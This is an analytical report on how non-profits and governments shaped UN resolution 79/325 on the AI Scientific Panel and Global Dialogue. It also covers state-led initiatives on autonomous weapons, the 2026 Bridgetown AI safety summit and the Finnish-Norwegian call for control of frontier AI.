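In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the talks. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) calls their leadership "key to reaching the consensus", which shows that governments, as well as institutes, claim credit for resolutions.

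Gómez and Chan consulted governments on 17 January 2025 and then invited everyone else to comment. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, stakeholders could submit an online form between 1 and 21 February. They could also join a virtual consultation on 18 February, scheduled for three hours in the invitation letter on the United Nations (2025) website.

A week after the form closed, the co-facilitators issued the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which outlined the points on which they saw agreement. Their covering letter (United Nations, 2025) describes the outline as "based on" member states' contributions and "considering" the consultation with stakeholders. The co-facilitators evidently listened to both groups but gave governments more weight.

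The zero draft followed on 19 March. Governments first read it on 1 April, and stakeholders had their one remaining scheduled meeting, an information session, the next day. On 4 April a group of organisations sent written comments in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025). Governments then went through five readings of the zero draft and three of its first revision (Rev 1).

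| Date in 2025 | Text | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Elements paper | Open nominations to the Panel, with a selection committee in charge |
| 19 March | Zero draft | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly |
| 15 May | Rev 1 | A single Panel of 40; a separate committee to appoint it; a "Plenary on AI" in which governments would discuss its work |
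| 4 June | Rev 2 | No committee and no Plenary; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints |
| 24 June | Rev 3 | Compulsory disclosure of interests; much more on capacity-building; a plan for a later resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | Rev 4 | A negotiated declaration in place of the later resolution |
| 26 August | Resolution 79/325 | "Common understandings" in place of the declaration |

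The UN's timetable ends at Rev 4, but *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a copy of the UN's document list, includes a Rev 5 dated 1 August.

Rev 1 was the most elaborate version of the draft resolution. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, describes the draft's twenty-person Independent Appointment Committee in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Governments would have nominated and elected ten members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. The Plenary on AI would have met twice a year as a subsidiary of the General Assembly.

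Both ideas disappeared within three weeks. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that Rev 2 contained fewer details about the Panel and the Dialogue than earlier versions. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that by mid-June the Group of 77 and China had declared that they could not support the draft. States reached consensus ten weeks later.

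### What outsiders asked for

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the most detailed design. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to give the Panel both scientific independence and political weight. Trager had also been a core contributor to the previous year's Carnegie and Oxford paper. The proposal is dated 28 April. The page presenting it, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), went online on 2 May, the day of the fourth reading, which left governments time to use the proposal before Rev 1.

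Under the Oxford plan, the General Assembly would elect 40 member states to an AI Advisory Council for three years. Each region would get three or four seats, the rest would be open to all, and by custom the leading AI countries would always be included. The council would approve the Panel's experts and annual report. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states.

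Morse and colleagues chose voting over the IPCC's consensus because the Panel had to report every year. With voting, a single government could register an objection without holding up publication. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 states approves updates to safety standards, and to the UN's civil aviation agency, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical experts.

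A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report. Current employees of governments or companies, and people who earned substantial consulting fees from either, could not join, but former employees could. Four permanent working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each group would have 15 to 20 members, up to three of whom could have ties to industry. Companies would have one advisory council and civil society groups another.

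Global Partners Digital (GPD) and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) were more concerned with human rights and open procedure. GPD calls itself a "social purpose company" and ECNL is an NGO in The Hague. Both campaign as well as do research, so they are borderline policy institutes. Their joint submission, *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, answered the February questionnaire.

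They wanted a Panel of 50 to 100 people, with experts on human rights, labour and the environment alongside computer scientists. A committee with members from every stakeholder group would oversee the selection after a public call. The Panel would write guidance on assessing AI's effects on human rights. The Dialogue would identify uses of AI that governments should prohibit, such as predictive policing and facial recognition in public spaces.

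The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network that includes IT for Change and Derechos Digitales, took the strictest position on company involvement. Its members asked the UN to bar industry-backed people from the Panel and let the Panel consult companies only on clearly defined terms, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. They also feared that governments might use a weak advisory body as an excuse to delay regulation.

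GPD also signed this submission, although its earlier joint paper with ECNL had been slightly less strict. That paper would have admitted independent experts nominated by the private sector, provided that companies did not pay them directly. It was therefore unclear from the two documents which rule GPD preferred.

For comparison, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, sent paragraph-by-paragraph comments on the zero draft. It wanted the Panel to summarise existing knowledge and do no new research. It argued that the Panel should include company scientists because many AI breakthroughs come from companies. It also asked for a mention of intellectual property and closer links with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, urged governments to keep both bodies flexible.

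Not all non-profit organisations wanted a stronger UN. Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington wrote to the co-facilitators on 21 February in favour of a limited role, and published the letter as *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* (Nabil, 2025). Outsiders asked for such different things that almost any text governments agreed on would have matched somebody's request.

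### The texts side by side

The "Forum" in this table is the Global Digital Justice Forum.

| Feature | Zero draft, March | What outsiders asked for | Resolution 79/325, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Panel | 20 experts and 40 advisers, all as individuals | Oxford: 15–20 experts plus four working groups. GPD and ECNL: 50–100 people from all stakeholder groups | 40 people, as individuals |
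| Who appoints them | The Secretary-General appoints the experts; the Assembly elects the advisers | Oxford: 40 states approve the Secretary-General's list. GPD and ECNL: an independent committee oversees selection | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure on nomination | Oxford: no current ties to industry or government. Forum: no industry-backed members. GPD and ECNL: declarations throughout the term. ICC: include company scientists | Disclosure on nomination and throughout the term; no UN employees |
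| Government control over reports | None | Carnegie and Oxford, 2024: governments help to write them. Oxford, 2025: 40 states approve them and can amend them by two-thirds | None; the Assembly hears updates up to twice a year |
| Military uses | No mention in the numbered paragraphs | GPD: criticised their exclusion | Excluded |
| Stakeholders in the Dialogue | A platform both "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder" | ICC: a single discussion for governments and stakeholders. GPD and ECNL: balanced representation, without the Assembly's restrictive rules | A joint plenary and thematic discussions, but governments alone agree the common understandings |

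The table answers at most the first two of the four questions that Betsill and Corell's work suggests, so it cannot show cause and effect.

In one of the table's matches, the negotiators influenced the institute. Oxford's council would have had 40 members, as the Panel does, but the number comes from the zero draft, which already had a 40-member Advisory Committee. Morse and colleagues revised their paper to respond to that draft, proposing 40 states in place of the draft's 40 individual advisers.

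### Choosing the Panel's members

In February, GPD and ECNL asked for an independent nomination committee. The elements paper then mentioned a selection committee, and Rev 1 proposed an Independent Appointment Committee, which GPD welcomed as an important improvement. This is one of the better cases for outside influence because the request came before both texts.

There is still no evidence linking the selection committee to GPD and ECNL's work. Such committees are common, and the co-facilitators attributed the main points of the elements paper to their consultations with governments. The committee in Rev 1 also had no seats reserved for stakeholders, a central aim of GPD and ECNL, and it was dropped in Rev 2. On Rietig's scale, GPD and ECNL could claim moderate influence at most.

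The final text did keep an open call for candidates, which they had also requested. But Oxford and the ICC supported open nominations too, and the elements paper already included them.

Oxford's plan resembles the final arrangement in a different way. Morse and colleagues wanted the Secretary-General to propose experts and a group of member states to approve them. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General proposes experts and all member states appoint them. But the sequence of drafts counts against Oxford's influence. Rev 1, the first draft after the paper appeared, moved away from this arrangement by having a committee choose the experts. The zero draft had already divided the appointments between the Secretary-General and the Assembly, so negotiators could easily have arrived at the final arrangement by merging its two groups into one Panel, without reading the Oxford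 paper.

Some of the later changes look like ordinary bargaining between governments. Rev 3 capped the Panel at two members of the same nationality. Rev 4 replaced this with a cap of two from the same affiliation, which would have put no specific limit on the number of Americans or Chinese. The final text applies both caps. In Rev 4 the co-facilitators also dropped a promise to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The final text restored the promise but not the words "and other nominations", which had accompanied it in Rev 2 and Rev 3. GPD had asked in June for stakeholders to have a larger role in choosing members, but on paper they ended up with a smaller one.

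### Conflicts of interest

The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests when nominated. GPD and ECNL wanted declarations to continue throughout a member's term, and the final text requires that. This is probably the closest match between a non-profit's request and the resolution.

However, the drafts did not change steadily in one direction. Rev 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) extended disclosure to the whole term but only "encourages" it. Rev 3 (2025) changed the verb to "requires". GPD's list of demands, published a week before Rev 3, did not include disclosure. A government may have objected to the weaker verb, or the co-facilitators may have reconsidered it. Disclosure faced little resistance, since even the ICC had welcomed it.

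The resolution bars UN employees from the Scientific Panel, but people who work for companies or governments can serve if they declare it, despite attempts to exclude them. No more than two members can share an affiliation, which at least limits how many seats one company can fill. The ICC got the outcome it wanted, but it did not need to change anyone's mind, because the zero draft had not excluded company scientists.

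The dispute continued after the resolution. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, who research AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had still not made clear how it understands or protects its independence. A stricter rule like Oxford's would have answered part of their criticism, but it would also have excluded many of the people who know most about frontier AI. That is presumably why Morse and colleagues allowed a few of them into the working groups.

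### Government control over reports

Governments did not adopt Oxford's central proposal, the council of states. The most similar body in any draft was the Plenary on AI in Rev 1, which appeared 17 days after the date on Oxford's paper. In the Plenary, governments would have discussed the Panel's work and helped elect the committee that chose the Panel's members.

The two bodies were quite different, although the timing suggests a link. Every member state would have belonged to the Plenary, whereas the council had 40 seats. The council's most important power was to amend reports, and CADE's account of Rev 1 doesn't mention such a power for the Plenary. According to GPD, the Group of 77 and China insisted that member states should lead AI governance, which explains the Plenary at least as well as the Oxford paper does. All that remains of the Plenary in the final text is the twice-yearly updates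 at which the Assembly can give its views.

Governments did not adopt the four fixed working groups either. Oxford had argued that naming the groups in advance would assure countries with different interests that the Panel would cover their subject. The zero draft instead let the experts set up groups as they saw fit, Rev 2 left groups out, and Rev 3 brought them back "as needed". Governments preferred, or at least accepted, leaving the choice of groups to the Panel.

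Researchers offered governments more control over a scientific report than governments took, which is slightly odd. Morse and colleagues reasoned that countries would pay more attention to a report they had approved. Later events partly support this, because the United States has dismissed the Panel as an overreach and never had to approve its findings. But the United States objected to the UN's role itself, and might have objected even more to a council with power over the text. Other governments might have used the council to remove findings about themselves, if they could gather 27 votes.

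### Military uses

The exclusion of military AI is the clearest defeat for an outsider. Rev 2 introduced the exclusion by describing the Compact as an agreement about "the non-military domain". On 17 June, GPD warned that this could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, even where they affect human rights.

The wording then became stricter. Rev 3 stated that the resolution did not cover the military development or use of AI. Rev 4, the last version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) before August, applied the same limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The final text kept that sentence almost word for word.

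Several governments with large armed forces had an obvious interest in this result. Negotiators could defend it without mentioning their armies, because the two bodies had been promised in the Compact, which Rev 2 described as covering only civilian matters. GPD was therefore asking governments to go beyond what they had agreed a year earlier, late in the negotiations and against the interests of powerful states. The climate talks suggest that outsiders rarely succeed in those conditions.

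### Stakeholders' place in the Dialogue

Of all the requests made during the negotiation, those of the ICC, the business association, most closely matched changes in the text. The ICC disliked the zero draft's phrase "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" because it suggested two separate discussions, one for governments and one for everyone else. It proposed "governments and all relevant stakeholders" instead, and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would work from existing science. Both changes appeared in the next draft, Rev 1, and remained in the final text. The ICC had also questioned a reference to "model biases", which is absent from the final text.

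This record may overstate the ICC's influence, though a policy institute might well present a similar one to donors as a success. The ICC openly took its phrase about stakeholders from the Compact, and governments often return to wording they have already accepted. Support for limiting the Panel to existing research was not confined to business. The IPCC works that way, the Carnegie and Oxford paper recommended it for the independent report on advanced AI, and GPD and ECNL wanted the Panel to build on other people's work. A panel of part-time experts with no new money could not have done much original research anyway. The ICC also did not get its way on several points, including intellectual property and a mention of the OECD.

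Global Partners Digital (GPD) thought that Rev 2 limited stakeholders to a single plenary session, but the wording is ambiguous. Rev 1 had described the thematic discussions as "multistakeholder", while Rev 2 and the final text apply that word to the plenary instead. In practice, the Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue let stakeholders apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, so the change mattered less than GPD had feared. GPD's later assessment, *UN AI Governance*, rates the Dialogue "partly open", with medium barriers to civil society.

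The bigger argument was over what the Dialogue would produce. GPD wanted it to avoid texts that governments negotiated alone. The ICC also wanted participants to share experience without being drawn into negotiating wording. But the Rev 3 draft called for consultations on a General Assembly resolution about AI governance, and the Rev 4 draft called for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration. In the last weeks, governments settled for the "common understandings", which are to take stakeholders' contributions into account.

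GPD, a human rights group, and the ICC, a business lobby, both got part of what they wanted, probably because some governments wanted it too. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the planned resolution as a contentious point in the talks and identifies the retreat from a declaration as the most significant change after Rev 4. A government that opposed the declaration could have blocked consensus, which neither group could do.

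GPD and ECNL can cite the separate item on human rights in the Dialogue's list of topics as a sign of their influence, but human rights already appeared in the elements paper and the zero draft, and the Compact's goals would have made them hard to leave out. The resolution leaves out the two groups' more specific requests, with no mention of the UN's human rights office, guidance on assessing AI's effects on rights, or a discussion of prohibited uses.

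### What governments wanted

The clearest influence in the drafts came from a bloc of governments, the Group of 77 and China. In Rev 2, the Dialogue's list of topics covered capacity-building in two words, "capacity gaps". By 17 June the bloc had said it could not support that draft and was calling for more help for developing countries. A week later, Rev 3 expanded the two words to 41, covering access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. It also added a paragraph on how UN agencies should help, and a topic on open-source software and open AI models.

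This sequence provides good evidence on all four questions. The bloc made a public demand, the text soon changed in the direction it had asked for, and its refusal to support the draft gave the co-facilitators a strong reason to act. Without that pressure, they would have had little reason to make such a large change. No institute's proposal has comparable evidence of influence. Institutes may have helped the bloc decide what to ask for, but its members had wanted computing power and skills for years.

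The Group's influence had limits. In March 2025 it commended the elements paper, which included a selection committee that was later dropped (G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025)). In February 2026 it recalled that it had always wanted the Panel's members to be selected openly and on merit, with regional diversity (G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026)). GPD and Oxford wanted much the same. When a large bloc and several institutes share an aim, the bloc's votes are usually the simpler explanation for the result.

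China is hard to separate from the Group because it joined the Group's statements. The Dialogue's list of topics also echoes the resolutions that China and the United States each sponsored in 2024, before any institute commented on the zero draft. The list includes capacity-building, as the Chinese resolution did, and opens with the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American one. Negotiators cited both resolutions in the preamble.

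The American position in 2025 is harder to reconstruct. The United States let the resolution pass in August and voted against the Panel's members six months later. Several changes would have suited a government suspicious of UN authority over AI. Rev 2 made the Panel's report "non-prescriptive", the military exclusion became firmer, and the declaration was dropped. But other countries also guard their military secrets and dislike instructions from the UN, and the drafts don't show who requested each change.

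The two bodies got no new budget, which also favoured a smaller design. Oxford's design needed a council of 40 states meeting three times a year, an expert committee meeting every month, four working groups with up to 80 members between them and two advisory councils. Even a government that admired the plan could have concluded that the UN could not afford it. Negotiators who need everyone's agreement also tend to cut committees, because each one is another thing to dispute.

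### What the public record leaves open

The UN has published drafts, letters and stakeholders' submissions, and blocs such as the Group of 77 publish their own statements. But informal readings produce no official record of who proposed each sentence or where the idea came from.

The record is therefore biased towards organisations that publish. Oxford's proposals are easy to compare with the resolution, and the comparison shows that most of them failed. The Simon Institute's workshops for negotiators took place largely out of view, so they may have had more influence than anything in the table, or almost none. This uncertainty is not evidence of hidden influence, because an institute that achieved nothing would leave the same gap in the record.

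People who took part could fill some of this gap. Chan and Gómez know which governments pressed for each change, and Pérez-Hernández, who advised them, may remember which outside papers their team read. Missions keep their own marked-up drafts. The three weeks between Rev 1 and Rev 2 would be the most useful period to examine first, because somebody then persuaded the co-facilitators to drop both the appointment committee that GPD had praised and the only body in the drafts that resembled Oxford's council.

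## What happens when an institute helps a government that leads an initiative?

A government that starts its own initiative has more freedom than the co-facilitators of resolution 79/325 had, because it can decide whom to invite and go ahead without the countries that object. Small and medium-sized states have led several such AI initiatives. The longest-running one concerns autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly excluded from the remit of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

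### The deadlock over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Since 2013, governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, a rule that prevented them from banning landmines in 1996.

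A few major military powers have repeatedly used that rule to block talks on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which co-founded the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In November 2023 the parties agreed only to spend up to 20 days over the next two years on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let diplomats discuss what a treaty might contain without agreeing to have one.

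The main legal dispute is whether the existing law of war is enough for autonomous weapons. It already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. Russia argues that these duties cover autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most participating governments reply that the law was not designed for targeting decisions made by machines, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

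The Geneva talks have another drawback for small countries. About a third of UN member states, many of them small or poor, have not joined the CCW, so they have no vote there on weapons that might be used against them.

### The route through the regions and the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty could not change the consensus rule, so they raised autonomous weapons in forums where the rule did not apply. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement at the General Assembly asking for agreed international rules, including prohibitions and regulations. In *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the statement as proof that governments could work together outside their usual groups.

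Regional conferences came next. Costa Rica hosted the first in February 2023, and more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments there called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Trinidad and Tobago hosted Caribbean governments that September, and the Philippines held a meeting in December. In April 2024, Sierra Leone brought West African governments together in Freetown, and Austria held a worldwide conference in Vienna.

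These meetings suited governments with small missions. A diplomat who has no instructions on autonomous weapons can follow a position her region has already agreed on, which her minister may have helped write. The meetings also took place before many governments had a fixed view, which is when Rietig found outside advice most effective in the climate talks.

In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Soon afterwards, Austria and 43 other states put a resolution before the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Committee votes on a draft before the full Assembly does, and neither needs consensus. Similar resolutions followed each year. This table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

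| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Set up informal talks in New York for 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked the Geneva forum to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations" |

Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* gives both votes for 2024. For 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the Committee's vote, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the Assembly's. In 2026, the Committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

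The 2025 New York talks were probably the most useful result for small states, because they were open to every UN member for the first time, and also to non-governmental organisations. The 2025 resolution then returned the subject to Geneva, because the Assembly could ask the CCW's parties to negotiate but could not make them.

Small changes in the vote totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that five states voted for the 2024 resolution in the full Assembly but not in committee: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Abstentions rose between the two votes, so these five had probably missed the first one rather than changed their minds. The Central African Republic is short of diplomats in Geneva, and a similar shortage in New York would explain its absence.

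A government that votes for a resolution may still oppose stronger action later. The United States voted for the resolution in committee in 2023, when the text did not start treaty negotiations, but three years later it opposed starting them.

### What non-profits contributed

The demand for a treaty came from outside government. Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 250 member organisations, began campaigning in April 2013, several months before the CCW's parties took up the subject. It is a campaign rather than a policy institute, but several of its members do legal and technical research.

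Costa Rica's foreign ministry organised the 2023 conference with FUNPADEM, a Costa Rican foundation for peace and democracy. The partnership was practical because only a government can invite other governments to negotiate a communiqué, while a non-profit can lend it staff for the preparations. A list of organisers doesn't show who paid for delegates' flights or who wrote the first draft of the communiqué. The conference's budget and drafts would answer both questions, and the answers would help in judging whose initiative it was.

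Non-profits also supplied legal ideas. Article 36, a small British organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In 2019, Stop Killer Robots published the elements it wanted in a treaty: a general duty to keep such control over the use of force, bans on some weapons, and positive duties for other weapons. No government has to accept these elements, but the phrase is still in use. The ICRC used it in November 2026 when it repeated its call for binding rules. Diplomats still argue about the phrase thirteen years after it was introduced, which is better evidence of influence on the debate than most institutes can offer.

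Stop Killer Robots also lobbied for the votes. Before the first resolution, it launched a public campaign urging governments to support the text, and it tracked their positions. Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported that 100 states supported negotiating new law. During the Geneva conference of November 2026, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The later count may cover only the governments in Geneva, so support has not necessarily fallen, but a small mission should ask how a campaign counts before repeating its total.

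The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has worked mainly on public opinion. Its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones kill people chosen by software, was shown to diplomats in Geneva. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's co-founders and a major funder of the Simon Institute, gave a keynote speech at the Vienna conference. These appearances show that the institute had access, but not that it drafted the communiqués or paid for the meetings.

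The coalition's own account, Stop Killer Robots (2023), attributes the text of the first resolution to a cross-regional group of states, which developed it through consultations in Geneva and New York. SGI, a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for disarmament, instead called the resolution the result of "the hard work of campaigners from around the world". Pressenza, a news agency focused on peace, wrote that the coalition's members had worked hard to support the joint statement of 2022.

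These accounts are compatible. On the four questions drawn from Betsill and Corell, the campaigners can show what they did and that governments then did something the campaigners had asked for. The evidence that one led to the other is mostly the campaigners' own testimony. Without them, Austria could have written a resolution alone, because it had its own experts and a long record in disarmament. Campaigners probably mattered more in the capitals of countries with no settled position, where one reminder before the vote could be enough.

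### The outcome in Geneva in November 2026

By autumn 2026, the states that wanted a treaty had some reason for hope. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 parties to the CCW had agreed a text on lethal autonomous weapons in its expert group, which the Netherlands chaired (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW's review conference in November open negotiations on a binding protocol.

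In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak. He says delegates met informally all week and never adopted an agenda.

After overnight talks, the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Rauf. That removed much of what the 70 states had asked for in 2022. Governments will not decide whether the instrument is binding until they have finished writing it.

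The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The expert group previously worked on elements of an instrument and can now write a whole one. But any party can still stop it, and Guterres's goal of a treaty by 2026 can no longer be met.

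Four years of resolutions therefore did not change the minds of the governments that mattered most in Geneva, but they produced a record of which countries want action and a majority that could try to negotiate elsewhere. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere if the next two years produce nothing. He compares this to the Oslo Process, through which governments agreed a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW in 2008.

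Such a move would give the leading states much more control over the text and non-profits more room to help, as it did with landmines. But someone would have to host and pay for the talks, and a treaty without the United States or Russia would not bind two of the countries most interested in building the weapons. The seven sponsors have to weigh a weak treaty that those countries might join against a strong one that they would not.

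### The Bridgetown summit

Two days after the Geneva conference ended, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some online. The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, AI company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior US diplomat and Chinese experts, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Military AI was off the agenda, as it had been at the Global Dialogue.

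The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text, so no delegation could block the outcome. This spared Barbados the kind of trouble that Russia had caused in Geneva, but it also meant that no government had to accept the outcome.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most advanced AI, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. They wanted stronger institutions for handling AI risks and support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

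Guterres made the largest request. He asked member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). As allAfrica lists its contents, the framework would include:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
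- agreed ways of testing AI systems
- standards and safeguards
- minimum rules on what developers disclose
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for every country in applying the rest

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that the framework would not be a treaty or regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. That makes a one-year deadline more plausible, since no country would have to ratify it. The hardest item is independent oversight of advanced models, because evaluators need access to models that a few companies control. Most of those companies are American, and the US government had already told the Security Council that it opposed "global governance" of AI. AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

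The framework also needs someone to take it forward. Guterres repeated his request at the Security Council the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. He told reporters he would advise his successor of the importance of controlling AI, though a new Secretary-General may have other priorities. The summit did not give any UN body the job of drafting the framework.

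### What Mottley asked for

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She warned that "the horse has already bolted" and that only governments willing to regulate could limit the growing concentration of power.

Her best-known demand, the "kill switch" for AI models, came from a question someone else asked during her public conversation with Guterres. She added the idea of making the switch a condition of sale, which is more practical because a small country that can't regulate a company in California can still refuse to buy from it.

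That refusal could leave Barbados without the system, because it is a small customer and a company might rather lose the sale than change its contract. If the Caribbean's governments bought AI systems together on the same terms, companies would find them harder to ignore. The summit participants' proposal for shared regional computing power relies on similar cooperation, though it concerns access to AI rather than protection from it.

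Poorer countries also have good reason to want protection. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. A government is likely to get only limited use from a kill switch if it has no one to notice when the switch is needed.

The UN News, Xinhua and AFP reports on the summit don't identify any policy institute as an adviser, speaker or funder. The "AI safety institutes" on the guest list are mostly government bodies that test AI models. Policy institutes may still have helped, since news reports seldom mention who wrote a briefing or paid for a flight, but these reports give no basis for crediting any of them with the summit or its Call. The organisers could clear this up by publishing a list of participants, advisers and donors.

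### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models before the summit. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. By then, 17 states and 10 AI developers supported a separate call from a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The developers' signatures may matter more than those of a few extra governments, because the developers would have to change how they work.

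Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that after Bridgetown, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call. Participants did ask for backing for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, which sounds like the same call. But worry about losing control of AI was common by November 2026, and Guterres had also raised it, so the participants might have asked for much the same thing without Stubb and Støre.

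Here too, the published accounts credit political leaders and do not mention a policy institute. Norway did pay for Camelli and de Mooij's agenda paper for the first Global Dialogue, which shows that its government uses institutes but is not evidence that one helped with the call.

### Ideas, work and credit

| | Autonomous weapons | Bridgetown summit | Finnish and Norwegian call |
|---|---|---|---|
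| Source of the idea | Campaigners first demanded a treaty; states chose the route through the Assembly | Guterres proposed the framework | Stubb and Støre issued it |
| Who did the work | States hosted conferences and drafted resolutions; non-profits helped to organise, lobbied and supplied legal ideas | Barbados and the UN hosted | The two governments gathered signatures |
| Who took the credit | Campaigners and governments | Guterres and Mottley | The Finnish government |
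| Result by early December 2026 | Four resolutions and a two-year mandate, but no treaty talks | A call for investment and a request for a framework | 32 states and the European Commission signed |

The role of non-profits is best documented for autonomous weapons, partly because that initiative is much older and campaigners want their work to be seen. Advisers who work privately for a president or prime minister have reason to keep their work out of sight. In a comparison of the three initiatives, public campaigns may therefore appear to matter more than private advice simply because they leave more evidence.

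None of the initiatives has placed a new legal duty on any government or company, though the two from 2026 are too recent to judge by that standard. Autonomous weapons are a better test. On that issue, the leading states achieved more in New York, where they needed a majority, than in Geneva, where they needed consensus. Outside help could win them votes, but it could not persuade Russia, whose agreement they needed for consensus.

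### Do small states gain a voice or lend their name?

Supporters say state-led initiatives give small countries a voice they would not otherwise have. Sceptics worry that a small government with few specialists will end up serving the aims of whoever supplies the plan, the staff and the money. A campaign can't introduce a resolution itself, so it benefits from a government sponsor, and a small state may be cheaper to help than a large one.

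The governments that led on autonomous weapons had their own reasons for doing so. Costa Rica has no army and depends more than most countries on others obeying the law. Sierra Leone saw what happens when armed groups get cheap weapons during its civil war from 1991 to 2002. Neither needed a non-profit to explain why rules might help, even if one helped with the organising. Both governments also stood to gain even without a treaty, because hosting a conference gives a small foreign ministry contacts and expertise it can use elsewhere. In 2025, Costa Rica's ambassador went on to co-lead the talks on the Scientific Panel.

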